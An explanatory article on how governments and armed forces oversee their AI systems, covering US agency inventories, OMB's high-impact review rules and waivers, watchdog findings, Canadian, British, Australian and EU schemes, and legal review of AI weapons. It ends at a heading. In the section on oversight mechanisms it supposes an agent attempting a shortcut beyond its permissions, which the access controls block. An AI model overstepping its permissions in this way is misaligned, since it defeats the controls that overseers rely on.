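# Oversight of AI Systems Used by Government and Defence Organisations

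## AI in government and defence, and what it means to oversee it

Governments use artificial intelligence to sort applications, translate speech, write software, search case files and pick out possible targets in drone footage. A deploying organisation is the ministry, agency or armed force that uses such a system. Oversight means the ways that organisation checks, limits, records and answers for what the system does. Most of this work happens inside the organisation. Oversight differs from the regulation of AI companies, which covers what a company may build and sell, but the two overlap whenever a government buys a company's product.

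US law defines AI broadly. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its chapter on AI applies the term to machine-based systems that work towards human-defined objectives and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An old statistical model for spotting fraud can fit that wording as easily as a chatbot.

Recent US documents also call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", because an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use those terms instead. Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new one. The term is awkward because AI companies usually use it for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities.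 Some agencies were still writing AI in early December, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Anyone searching federal records from this period has to try both terms.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system gives each case a score. Suppose a tax authority has millions of returns and a few thousand auditors. It trains a model on past audits, and the model scores each new return by how closely it resembles those found to be wrong. Staff then open the returns with the highest scores. A benefits agency can do the same with claims. Whoever sets the cut-off largely decides whom the agency will investigate, even though the model formally decides nothing, and staff may never look at a return that scores low. The US Bureau of Prisons is developing a system of this kind to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct".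 Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, object that it would send people into high-security confinement before they had done anything wrong in custody, but concede that prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades.

A chat assistant works differently because it has no fixed task. People can use the same assistant to write a memo about parking or summarise someone's disciplinary file, so nobody can settle in advance what it is for. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, opened in December 2025 and gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was available first, and ChatGPT and Grok were added in August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it. *The military's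 ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that staff may use it with controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by law or policy. A user types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and data, without a person approving each step. For example, a supply office might tell an agent to keep a repair workshop stocked with spare parts. The agent compares the stock database with the repair schedule. It then logs in to the ordering system with an account the office gave it, places an order before anyone has reviewed it, and emails the workshop.

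Pentagon staff have built many agents on GenAI.mil, but the word "agent" covers a wide range of tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a House subcommittee two examples in May 2026. One kind of agent queries the US Code to meet legislative requirements, and another gives guidance on the law of armed conflict (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Both sound more like a chat assistant with a reference library than like the agent in the supply office.

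### How much AI governments use

The fullest public count of government AI use comes from the United States, where civilian agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The latest inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70 per cent, and FedScoop gives earlier totals of 2,133 for 2024 and roughly 700 for 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a lower 2024 total of 1,757, which would mean the number more than doubled in 2025. The higher 2024 figure seems more reliable because it fits the 69 per cent growth reported in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The lower figure may have been counted before all agencies had reported.

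Some of the growth only reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. Not all the entries are running systems. Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known stage were pilots or had not started, and agencies had already retired about 9 per cent of all listed uses. Newer kinds of system account for much of the rise. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, reports that uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at eleven agencies it examined.

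An inventory entry also does not show how many people a use involves. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, told agencies in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) to report common commercial products separately, without an entry for each use. The 3,611 entries may therefore include a pilot with five users but omit a chatbot used by ten thousand employees. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given such a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, FedScoop reported. Many entries do concern serious matters. Brookings counted 170 Justice Department entries that support law enforcement, 166 Department of Veterans Affairs entries that support health care, and 17 Social Security Administration entries that support services and benefits. Across the government, agencies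 labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people.

The Pentagon is exempt from this inventory, so the public learns about its AI use mostly from what officials choose to announce. Stanley put GenAI.mil at over 1.2 million users in May 2026, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) reported more than 1.6 million within the portal's first six months. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, told a conference that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Mazol added that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

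That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is higher than Mazol's figure for everyone who had ever used it, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. It seems more likely that the figure was out of date, because *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had reported the same 1.7 million three weeks earlier.

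### The five mechanisms of oversight

Organisations oversee these systems through five mechanisms, and people often blur them together. One question picks out each.

| Mechanism | Question | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | May we use it? | A decision inside the organisation, before or during use, on whether and under what conditions a system may run |
| Access control | What may it reach? | Rules and software that decide which person or program may use which data or function |
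| Human approval | Who agrees to this act? | A requirement that a person accept the system's recommendation before it takes effect |
| Audit | What happened? | An examination, by someone who did not run the system, of whether it met stated requirements |
| Accountability | Who answers for it? | A relation in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences |

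A benefits agency might want to use a model to score claims for signs of fraud. When its reviewers examine the plan before launch, they might allow staff to use the score to choose which claims to read first, but forbid using it to stop a payment. That decision would then apply to every claim the model scores.

So far the prohibition exists only in a document. The agency's engineers enforce it through access control, by letting the program read claim records but giving it no permission to write to the payment system. If a programmer later makes a mistake, or an agent tries a shortcut, the payment system rejects the attempted change. But this check depends only on the program's permissions, so the result is the same whether or not the claimant is a fraudster.

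Human approval is the only one of the five forms of oversight in which a person considers the merits of a single act before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker reads the file, looks at the score and decides whether to suspend the payment. This form also uses the most staff time, because someone must attend to each act, and an organisation will run out of staff time long before it runs out of computing power.

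An audit takes place after the system has been in use. The auditor samples last year's suspended claims, reads the logs (time-stamped records of what the system received, did and changed) and checks them against what the reviewers allowed. The reviewers had to predict how the system would behave, and the auditor can find out whether they were right. The auditor needs some independence, because the people who ran the system have a stake in the findings.

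An audit can establish that an agency wrongly suspended a thousand payments, but no one may have to act on that finding. Accountability begins when a named official has to explain the suspensions to a court, minister or parliamentary committee that can order repayment, change the rules or remove the official.

One strong oversight mechanism does not make up for the absence of another. Caseworkers may carefully approve each suspension even though the agency never had the legal power to run the scheme. An agent can also do a lot of damage without exceeding its permissions. For example, the one in the supply office could order ten thousand of the wrong part from a supplier it was allowed to use.

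### The deploying organisation and the developer

The developer is the company or team that built the system. It is sometimes part of the deploying organisation, but usually an outside firm is involved. Most entries in the 2025 US inventory do not identify who built the system. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, Brookings found that about 63 per cent involved contractors, as did 72 per cent of those in full deployment. The supply chain may include more than one firm. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI model Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In that case, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the supplier and the Pentagon the deploying organisation.

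Developers test what they sell, often at length, but a buyer can't rely on those tests to answer its own questions.

Lawfulness is the simpler half of the problem. It usually depends on how a model is used rather than on the model itself. The legal question may be whether an agency has the power to stop a particular payment on particular grounds, whether it may use data that people handed over for another purpose, or whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The same fraud model may therefore be lawful in one office and unlawful in another, even if its code is identical.

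Whether a model is fit for purpose depends just as much on where it is used. Suppose a developer's tests find that its model flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. An agency where one claim in five is fraudulent runs 10,000 claims through it. The model flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 400 of the 8,000 honest ones, so about 18 per cent of the flagged claims are honest. A second agency, where one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, also runs 10,000 claims through the model. It flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so roughly 85 per cent of the flagged claims are honest. The developer's test was accurate for both agencies, but suspending payments because of a flag alone would be foolish only at the second.

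The value of an AI system also depends on what would happen without it. US Customs and Border Protection uses AI translation when no human interpreter is available. Sanders and Schneier accept that an interpreter picks up nuance that the software misses, but think an officer with a competent AI translator is better off than one who cannot communicate at all. Whether that holds depends on how the border post is staffed, which no developer can test.

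Stanley made a similar point about war, telling the subcommittee that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" and that the department has operational data and mission constraints no private company can replicate. If so, no private company can run the decisive test either.

The developer's tests still have value. A deploying organisation seldom knows how a commercial model was trained, and it may have few staff who could interpret that information. Brookings found that just under 3 per cent of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the US government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Many agencies will rely on the developer's evidence because they lack their own, even when it fits their case poorly.

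### The chain of authority, and what secrecy takes away

A public body has only the powers that someone has given it. The legislature approves the money and passes a law giving powers to a minister, or in the United States to the head of a department, who delegates some of them to officials. An official then sets up the AI system and decides what data and permissions it gets. In the armed forces, authority passes from the government through commanders to the system's operator. At each level, people explain to those above them how they have used their authority. Nobody can discipline or dismiss software, so the people above the system have to answer for what it does.

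Much of the chain of oversight for American civilian agencies is on the public record. According to GAO, Congress wrote the duty to keep AI inventories into law in 2022, OMB issues the instructions, and a chief AI officer in each agency tracks the riskier uses.

In defence the same links exist, but outsiders see much less of them. Stanley's appearance before the House subcommittee was one such link, an official explaining himself to the legislature. Much of his statement concerned the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data and helps commanders choose targets. According to Stanley, it and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, which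 is presumably a different step, though he defined neither. Maven had over 50,000 users at that point and more than 100,000 by September, as Harper reported. Stanley's written statement includes no error rate, no count of the recommendations that officers rejected and no figure for civilian harm. Members may have asked for all three behind closed doors, but the public has no way to know.

Secrecy leaves the chain of accountability in place but excludes most of the people who could check it. Commanders still have superiors, and legislators on the right committees can still get classified briefings. Secrecy shuts out journalists, researchers, most courts and the people affected. Someone whose benefits stop gets a letter and can appeal, but someone who loses a house to an air strike will probably never learn whether software had ranked it as a target. Because the civilian inventory is public,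 outside readers could spot NASA's odd jump from 18 uses to 425, and a reporter could ask the agency about it. Nobody outside can do the same for the Pentagon. More of its AI will soon be secret too. Mazol told the September conference that the department would put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on its secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programmes, which are even more closely guarded.

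The civilian record also has gaps. The Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because it withholds some information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Agencies write their own entries, and Sanders and Schneier found that a typical description is one sentence long. An earlier GAO audit recommended that fifteen agencies add required information to their inventories and bring them into line with the guidance. Brookings notes that the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025. Even a complete entry would describe a system and its purpose but seldom show how often the system was wrong or whom it hurt.

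Other countries disclose different kinds of information. Canada has long required agencies to assess the risks of systems that make administrative decisions about people, and it opened a register of AI uses in 2025. France passed a law in 2016 that makes the algorithms behind automated administrative decisions subject to public records requests. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, largely because it discloses so much in one place. This does not mean that its agencies use more AI than others or oversee it less well.

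## Review before use in civilian agencies

US civilian agencies review their AI under a procedure set out in memorandum M-25-21, which Russell Vought, the director of OMB, sent to every agency head in April 2025. In the memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) asked agencies to adopt AI faster, with fewer "bureaucratic bottlenecks", but also to put safeguards around the riskiest uses. The memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration had issued in March 2024, but it kept many of the same safeguards.

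It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to adopt the safeguards. The safeguards do apply to the Pentagon's other systems, even though the Pentagon publishes no inventory.

### Finding the AI and labelling it

An agency must first compile an inventory of its AI, covering projects in development, pilots, running systems, uses retired since the last inventory, and AI that a supplier has built into other software. OMB told agencies to include a use when in doubt. Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. An agency may withhold an entry that the law protects from disclosure, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

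Officials then decide whether each use is high-impact. A use qualifies if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on someone's rights or privacy, access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. A use can qualify with or without human oversight.

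The memorandum also lists fifteen categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing visa applicants, screening job candidates and detecting benefit fraud. The benefits agency would therefore have to presume that its fraud model is high-impact. An official who thought otherwise would have to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who could reopen the question at any time. The agency would also have to publish a summary of the decision.

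This presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers AI in those fifteen categories only where the output is a principal basis for a decision. An official can avoid it by arguing that the output is one input among several. Agencies removed the label from 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact, and many of them gave this reason, as Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop. Wirtschafter called the definition "extremely narrow".

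The 445 uses that kept the label made up 12 per cent of the 2025 inventory. In 2024, when the labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", the share was roughly 16 per cent. Part of the fall comes from NASA, which newly listed its research projects but has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent. If agencies had kept the label on the 110 uses, the share with NASA included would have been about 15 per cent, so the "principal basis" test probably accounts for much of the change.

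Agencies' inventories also differ a great deal. According to Government Executive (2026), Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 uses, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest inventory in the government but labelled only a very small part of it high-impact, which is odd for a department that deals with public health.

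### The minimum practices

A high-impact use has to meet seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the system against expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce its risks |
| Impact assessment | Analyse in writing whom the system may affect, and have an official sign for the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for harm, falling performance and changes to the system or its data |
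| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output of that particular system |
| Human oversight | Assign suitable oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The impact assessment is the central part of the review. In it, the benefits agency would have to state the fraud model's purpose and what the model should achieve compared with the current way of finding fraud. The agency would describe the model's data and explain why they suit that purpose. It would also set out the likely effects on claimants' privacy and civil rights, the measures it will take against them, the costs, and a schedule for repeating the assessment.

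Someone in the agency who did not help develop the model then reviews the assessment and writes down any concerns. These go to the official who will accept the risk, and the agency can deploy the model once that official signs. The reviewer has no veto, so the official can sign despite serious concerns, but the signature records who made the decision. Vought encourages agencies to give the job of accepting the risk to officials who also answer for the programme's results. They know the work best, but they may also be the people who most want the system to go ahead.

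Commercial products are harder to test because an agency often cannot see inside them. The agency may send the product test cases and study the answers, or give its data to the supplier, which runs the test and returns the results. If the supplier also trains its model on the test data, the score will overstate the model's performance, so the memorandum recommends that agencies check for this.

### Waivers and pilots

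A waiver is a recorded decision to set aside a requirement for one system. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, and the officer cannot delegate that power. Meeting the requirement must either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, and publish a summary with the justification. Even if an agency keeps a use secret, it must publish the number of requirements it has waived. The National Archives was slightly stricter and limited waivers to "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

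The chief AI officer is an awkward choice for this power, because the same memorandum makes that officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. But a senior official outside the programme is still better placed to decide on an exemption than the team that wants it.

Pilots are exempt without a waiver. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, which must be limited in scale and duration. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should apply the practices where practicable. But the memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. A pilot that handles 5,000 real claims can harm all 5,000 claimants, and an agency under pressure has an incentive to keep calling its system a pilot so that it stays exempt.

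### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. From 3 April 2026, they had to safely stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. Some had set up internal processes for this. FedScoop reported that Labor had an impact assessment form, Homeland Security had written a risk management framework, and Energy had a working group on high-impact AI.

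FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports uneven results, based on inquiries to 28 agencies and a reading of their updated inventories.

Veterans Affairs filled in all nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools for reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to development. Its original inventory listed 215 high-impact uses, which suggests that most were not yet in full operation and so not subject to the deadline.

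The Labor Department reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory lists just one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA reported that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete and that staff were still developing the monitoring procedures. The State Department provided no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

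Other agencies complied by reclassifying their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that an AI records system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Either change may have been right, since an assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for any significant decision. But reclassifying a system takes far less work than testing it, and removes the duty to test.

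The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's inventory matters most because its agents use Mobile Fortify, an app that photographs a person and matches the face against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but it had known the deadline for a year.

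Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review, even though the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and so no review was required. Waivers may be rare because agencies met the requirements, or because officials who wanted to avoid a requirement found it easier to drop the high-impact label, keep the system in a pilot or miss the deadline. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given how many agencies did one of these things.

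### What the watchdogs found

Auditors have checked some of the inventories, and they found trouble at the first step, before anyone had assessed a single risk.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the information that federal guidance required. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the twenty gave comprehensive information for every use. The other fifteen had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development, and two had listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is slow progress for a year and a half, although the rules changed in the meantime.

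The Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans, advice and help winning federal contracts, is the clearest individual case. For GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, auditors interviewed the agency's officials, read its policies and an internal list of AI uses, and compared what they learned with the legal requirements. They found that the agency had published its first inventory of AI uses on 12 March 2026, more than five years after an executive order first called for one.

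The agency had been using a machine-learning model to catch fraud in pandemic loans since 2021. But from 2021 to 2023, officials believed they had nothing to report, because those compiling the information had not asked anyone outside the technology office. In 2024, the agency drew up an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It never did, and officials could not tell GAO why. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had written down the key decisions.

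The agency paused all its AI in March 2025 while new managers reviewed it. The inventory it eventually published listed seven uses with 2025 start dates, though officials told GAO that all seven were at an early stage and had no end users. GAO recommended written procedures and defined responsibilities, and the agency agreed.

That did not show how well the agency judged risk. It identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September 2026, its inspector general (the watchdog inside the agency) asked for better classification of high-impact uses, an AI governance board and a strategy for generative AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Officials had told GAO in April that an AI Governance Council was already running small pilots, so the inspector general evidently did not think the council was enough.

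The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the national tax service, leaves much of its AI off the public list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses there in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Outsiders cannot see those 65, so oversight of them depends entirely on internal checks.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined those checks in a September 2026 report. Its staff interviewed IRS programme managers and data scientists and reviewed the documents behind five AI uses. One had documents setting out how the IRS had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said that staff had done the checks and found the data suitable, but had not prioritised documenting or standardising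 the work.

The five cases show that the tax service's procedure allowed a high-impact model to pass without a record of the data checks, but they are too few to support a percentage for the whole service. The finding does not establish that the data were bad, and the managers may well have done everything they described. Without a record, however, neither the inspector general nor a new manager could confirm or repeat the checks.

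Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had also not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI. The agency agreed to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact AI it had already deployed. That date is seven months after OMB's deadline, and agencies were required to stop using AI that lacked an assessment.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

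Canada scores a system's impact, while American officials answer what is essentially a yes-or-no question about it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of more than 100 questions, and publish the result.

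Some questions measure risk, such as whether the people affected are especially vulnerable, whether the decision is reversible, how the algorithm works and where its data come from. The answers add up to a raw impact score. Other questions cover mitigation, such as whether the department has consulted experts, tested the data for bias and set up a way to appeal. These produce a separate mitigation score.

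Suppose that a Canadian department plans a model that recommends which benefit claims to suspend, and that its risk answers earn 56 per cent of the possible points. The tool then looks at the mitigation score. If the department earned at least 80 per cent of the points available for mitigation, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. If it earned less, the tool deducts nothing. Let's say that this department earned 82 per cent. Its final score is:

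56 × 0.85 = 47.6 per cent

The four impact levels are Level I (up to 25 per cent), Level II (26 to 50), Level III (51 to 75) and Level IV (76 to 100). The model is in Level II. If its mitigation score had been 79 per cent, its impact score would have stayed at 56 per cent, which is in Level III.

At Level II, the department must have an outside expert or similar body review the system and must tell people that it is using automation, but the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, a person must make the final decision. A few extra points for mitigation can therefore remove the human decision-maker from every suspended claim. The same can happen with any system whose raw score is between 51 and about 59 per cent.

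The scoring is useful because departments answer the same questions, duties rise with risk, and readers can see which answers produced the result. But each department scores itself, and officials who know the thresholds will know which answers they need. Departments also earn mitigation points for having a process, whether or not it works. For example, a department can earn points for setting up an appeal route and then take eleven months to answer each appeal.

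### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain relies more on disclosure. Since 2024, its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required central government departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part on the data, the role of staff, the risks and any impact assessments. Outsiders can use a record to criticise a tool, but publishing one does not give a department permission to use the tool, and even a bad system can have a complete record.

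Australia's approach is closer to the American one. The second version of its Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government took effect on 15 December 2025, with its requirements phased in after that date. It requires agencies to keep an internal register of AI uses that meet its criteria. For each use, they must name an accountable person and assess the impact. Because the register is internal, the public sees only a general statement of how each agency uses AI and cannot examine the register as FedScoop's reporters examined the American inventories.

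The EU's AI Act has the force of law, which the other three policies mostly lack. It treats some uses as high-risk, including AI that helps decide who gets public benefits. A public body that deploys such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it and report the results to a supervisory authority. The body must also register the use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

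These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Systems for public authorities that are already on the market when the rules start to apply have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. An old benefits system could therefore go unreviewed for years longer than a new one, even though it may never have been tested.

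### Uses that slip past the review

All these procedures depend on an agency being able to recognise a use of AI and understand what it does. This is hard in at least three situations.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, issued a memo on AI that supports the evaluation of applicants. The office advised that such uses are likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The two positions are compatible only if the AI's output, which is officially advice, is not a principal basis for the decision.

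Whether a tool's output is a principal basis for decisions depends on what staff do in practice. If a tool recommends rejecting 600 of 1,000 applicants and staff overrule it only three times, its output would seem to be a principal basis, whatever is written on the form. Still, a high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, because careful staff would also agree often with a very good tool. A better check is to have staff judge a sample of applicants without seeing the recommendations. If they reject a much smaller share than they do when they see them, the tool is driving the decisions.

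An agency can only run this check once people are using the tool, but the review is supposed to happen before then. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, suggested a simpler test to FedScoop: whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That would cover far more systems, including some harmless ones, and agencies would complain about the workload. It still seems the better rule for benefits, policing and hiring, where a wrongful refusal can easily go unnoticed. Vought partly concedes the point, since the memorandum's account of AI risk includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, but the safeguards are tied to the narrower test.

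A chat assistant poses a different problem, because its use can change without any change to the software. OMB lets agencies report common uses, such as drafting documents and summarising long reports, as a group. Suppose an office gets a chat assistant for those purposes, and a caseworker later begins to paste in claimants' medical files and ask which claimants qualify for disability benefits. Under OMB's rules, this is a new high-impact use that needs its own entry and assessment. The definition of a "significant modification" includes a significant change in a system's intended purpose.

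The rule covers this case, but perhaps nobody will apply it. The office has not bought or installed anything, and the caseworker probably sees the task as summarising a long report, which is on the approved list. Reviewers would learn about this use only if the caseworker told them or someone examined how staff use the assistant. An agency can reduce the problem by approving named tasks and blocking the assistant from certain records, but that requires access controls as well as a review.

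The last situation is an update from a supplier. It may add an AI feature that ranks files by importance to a records system the agency bought years ago, or replace the model the agency tested with a new one. AI embedded in other software belongs in the inventory, and the agency must monitor for changes after deployment and reassess a high-impact system after a significant modification. The agency can meet these requirements only if it finds out about the update. OMB encourages agencies to consider contract terms on monitoring, but the memorandum does not require suppliers to give notice of every change.

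A fixed test can give an agency some protection against unannounced changes to a model. The benefits agency might keep 500 old claims with known correct outcomes, hide them from the supplier and run them through the model every month. If the model used to flag 5 per cent of the honest claims and now flags 9 per cent, something has changed. The test won't reveal a new feature that nobody thought to examine, so the agency also needs either a notice clause or an alert administrator.

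### Does review change anything?

Much of this arguably produces only paperwork. For the public inventory, agencies are asked to choose from set answers on whether they have tested a high-impact system, but they are not asked for its error rate. An agency whose model performed badly in testing can therefore truthfully report that the model was tested. It can also remove most of its duties by changing one label. The reviewer of an impact assessment cannot stop the system, and the people who fill in the forms often work for the programme that wants to use it.

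Filling in the forms also takes time that staff could spend on testing. GAO counted 94 AI requirements in federal law, executive orders and guidance that apply to or affect the whole government, although many fall on a few central bodies. Experts whom GAO consulted for its small business report complained that officials who authorise new technology each ask for different information, which slows everyone down. If such delays mean that a good translation tool reaches a border post a year late, people are worse off in the meantime, and inventories do not record that loss.

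The strongest evidence that the review requirement had an effect is that agencies stopped using some systems. The Department of Labor paused or discontinued uses that did not meet the standard, and NASA removed non-compliant uses from its inventory. Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact uses from deployment around the time of the deadline. The State Department retired one that had been in a pilot, although its spokesperson denied that it had decommissioned anything. It is unlikely that all these agencies would have acted in the same few weeks without a requirement.

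This is decent evidence that a deadline backed by a threat can get agencies to act, but weaker evidence that review catches dangerous systems. Four withdrawals against 90 uses that stayed in place is about 4 per cent, and Veterans Affairs has not explained publicly why the four were withdrawn. They may have been risky, or just too minor to justify the paperwork. The count also misses proposals that staff abandoned or redesigned early because they knew a review was coming, which could easily be the most important effect.

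The paperwork is also more useful than its critics suggest, because the next official, an auditor or a court can compare a written assessment with what the system actually did. Nobody at the Small Business Administration could explain the missing 2024 inventory because the people who knew had left without recording anything. The tax service may have checked its data thoroughly, but it could not prove this for four of five uses. The form becomes useless when it records that a test took place but omits the result. OMB could fix that by adding a field for the error rate to the inventory.

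## Review before use in defence

The safeguards that civilian agencies must apply to high-impact AI do not cover national security systems. Armed forces rely mostly on procedures developed for guns and missiles. Lawyers check whether a new weapon is lawful, senior officials decide whether to allow weapons that choose their own targets, and testers find out what a system can do. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, list these separately because all three are called "review".

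| | Legal review | US senior review | Test and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new or modified weapon | A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, unless exempt | Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and later changes to it |
| Who decides | Government lawyers | Three top officials, before development and again before fielding | Testers report, and others decide whether to field |
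| Evidence | Design, intended use, accuracy | Design, test plans or results, training, legal review | Software checks and realistic trials |
| What falls outside | The lawfulness of a particular attack | Semi-autonomous weapons, some defensive weapons, mines, cyber tools | Whether anyone ought to use the system |

### The legal review

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions' rules on protecting people in war. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews, and no international body checks them. The article does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders rarely see the reasoning.

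The United States has never ratified the protocol. Its armed forces have reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and a Pentagon directive on acquisition now requires these reviews, according to Wood and Hamilton. Britain has ratified the protocol, so its reviews are a treaty obligation.

Before troops use a weapon, lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether troops can direct it at a particular military target. They can settle the last point for a rifle from its design, but an AI weapon's accuracy depends much more on where troops use it. A drone that recognises tanks well in open desert may mistake tractors for tanks in a farming village. The lawyers therefore need test results from places like those where troops will fly the drone, and they may approve it for only some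 of them.

A favourable review of a weapon does not make every attack with it lawful. Before each strike, the commander still has to judge whether the target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

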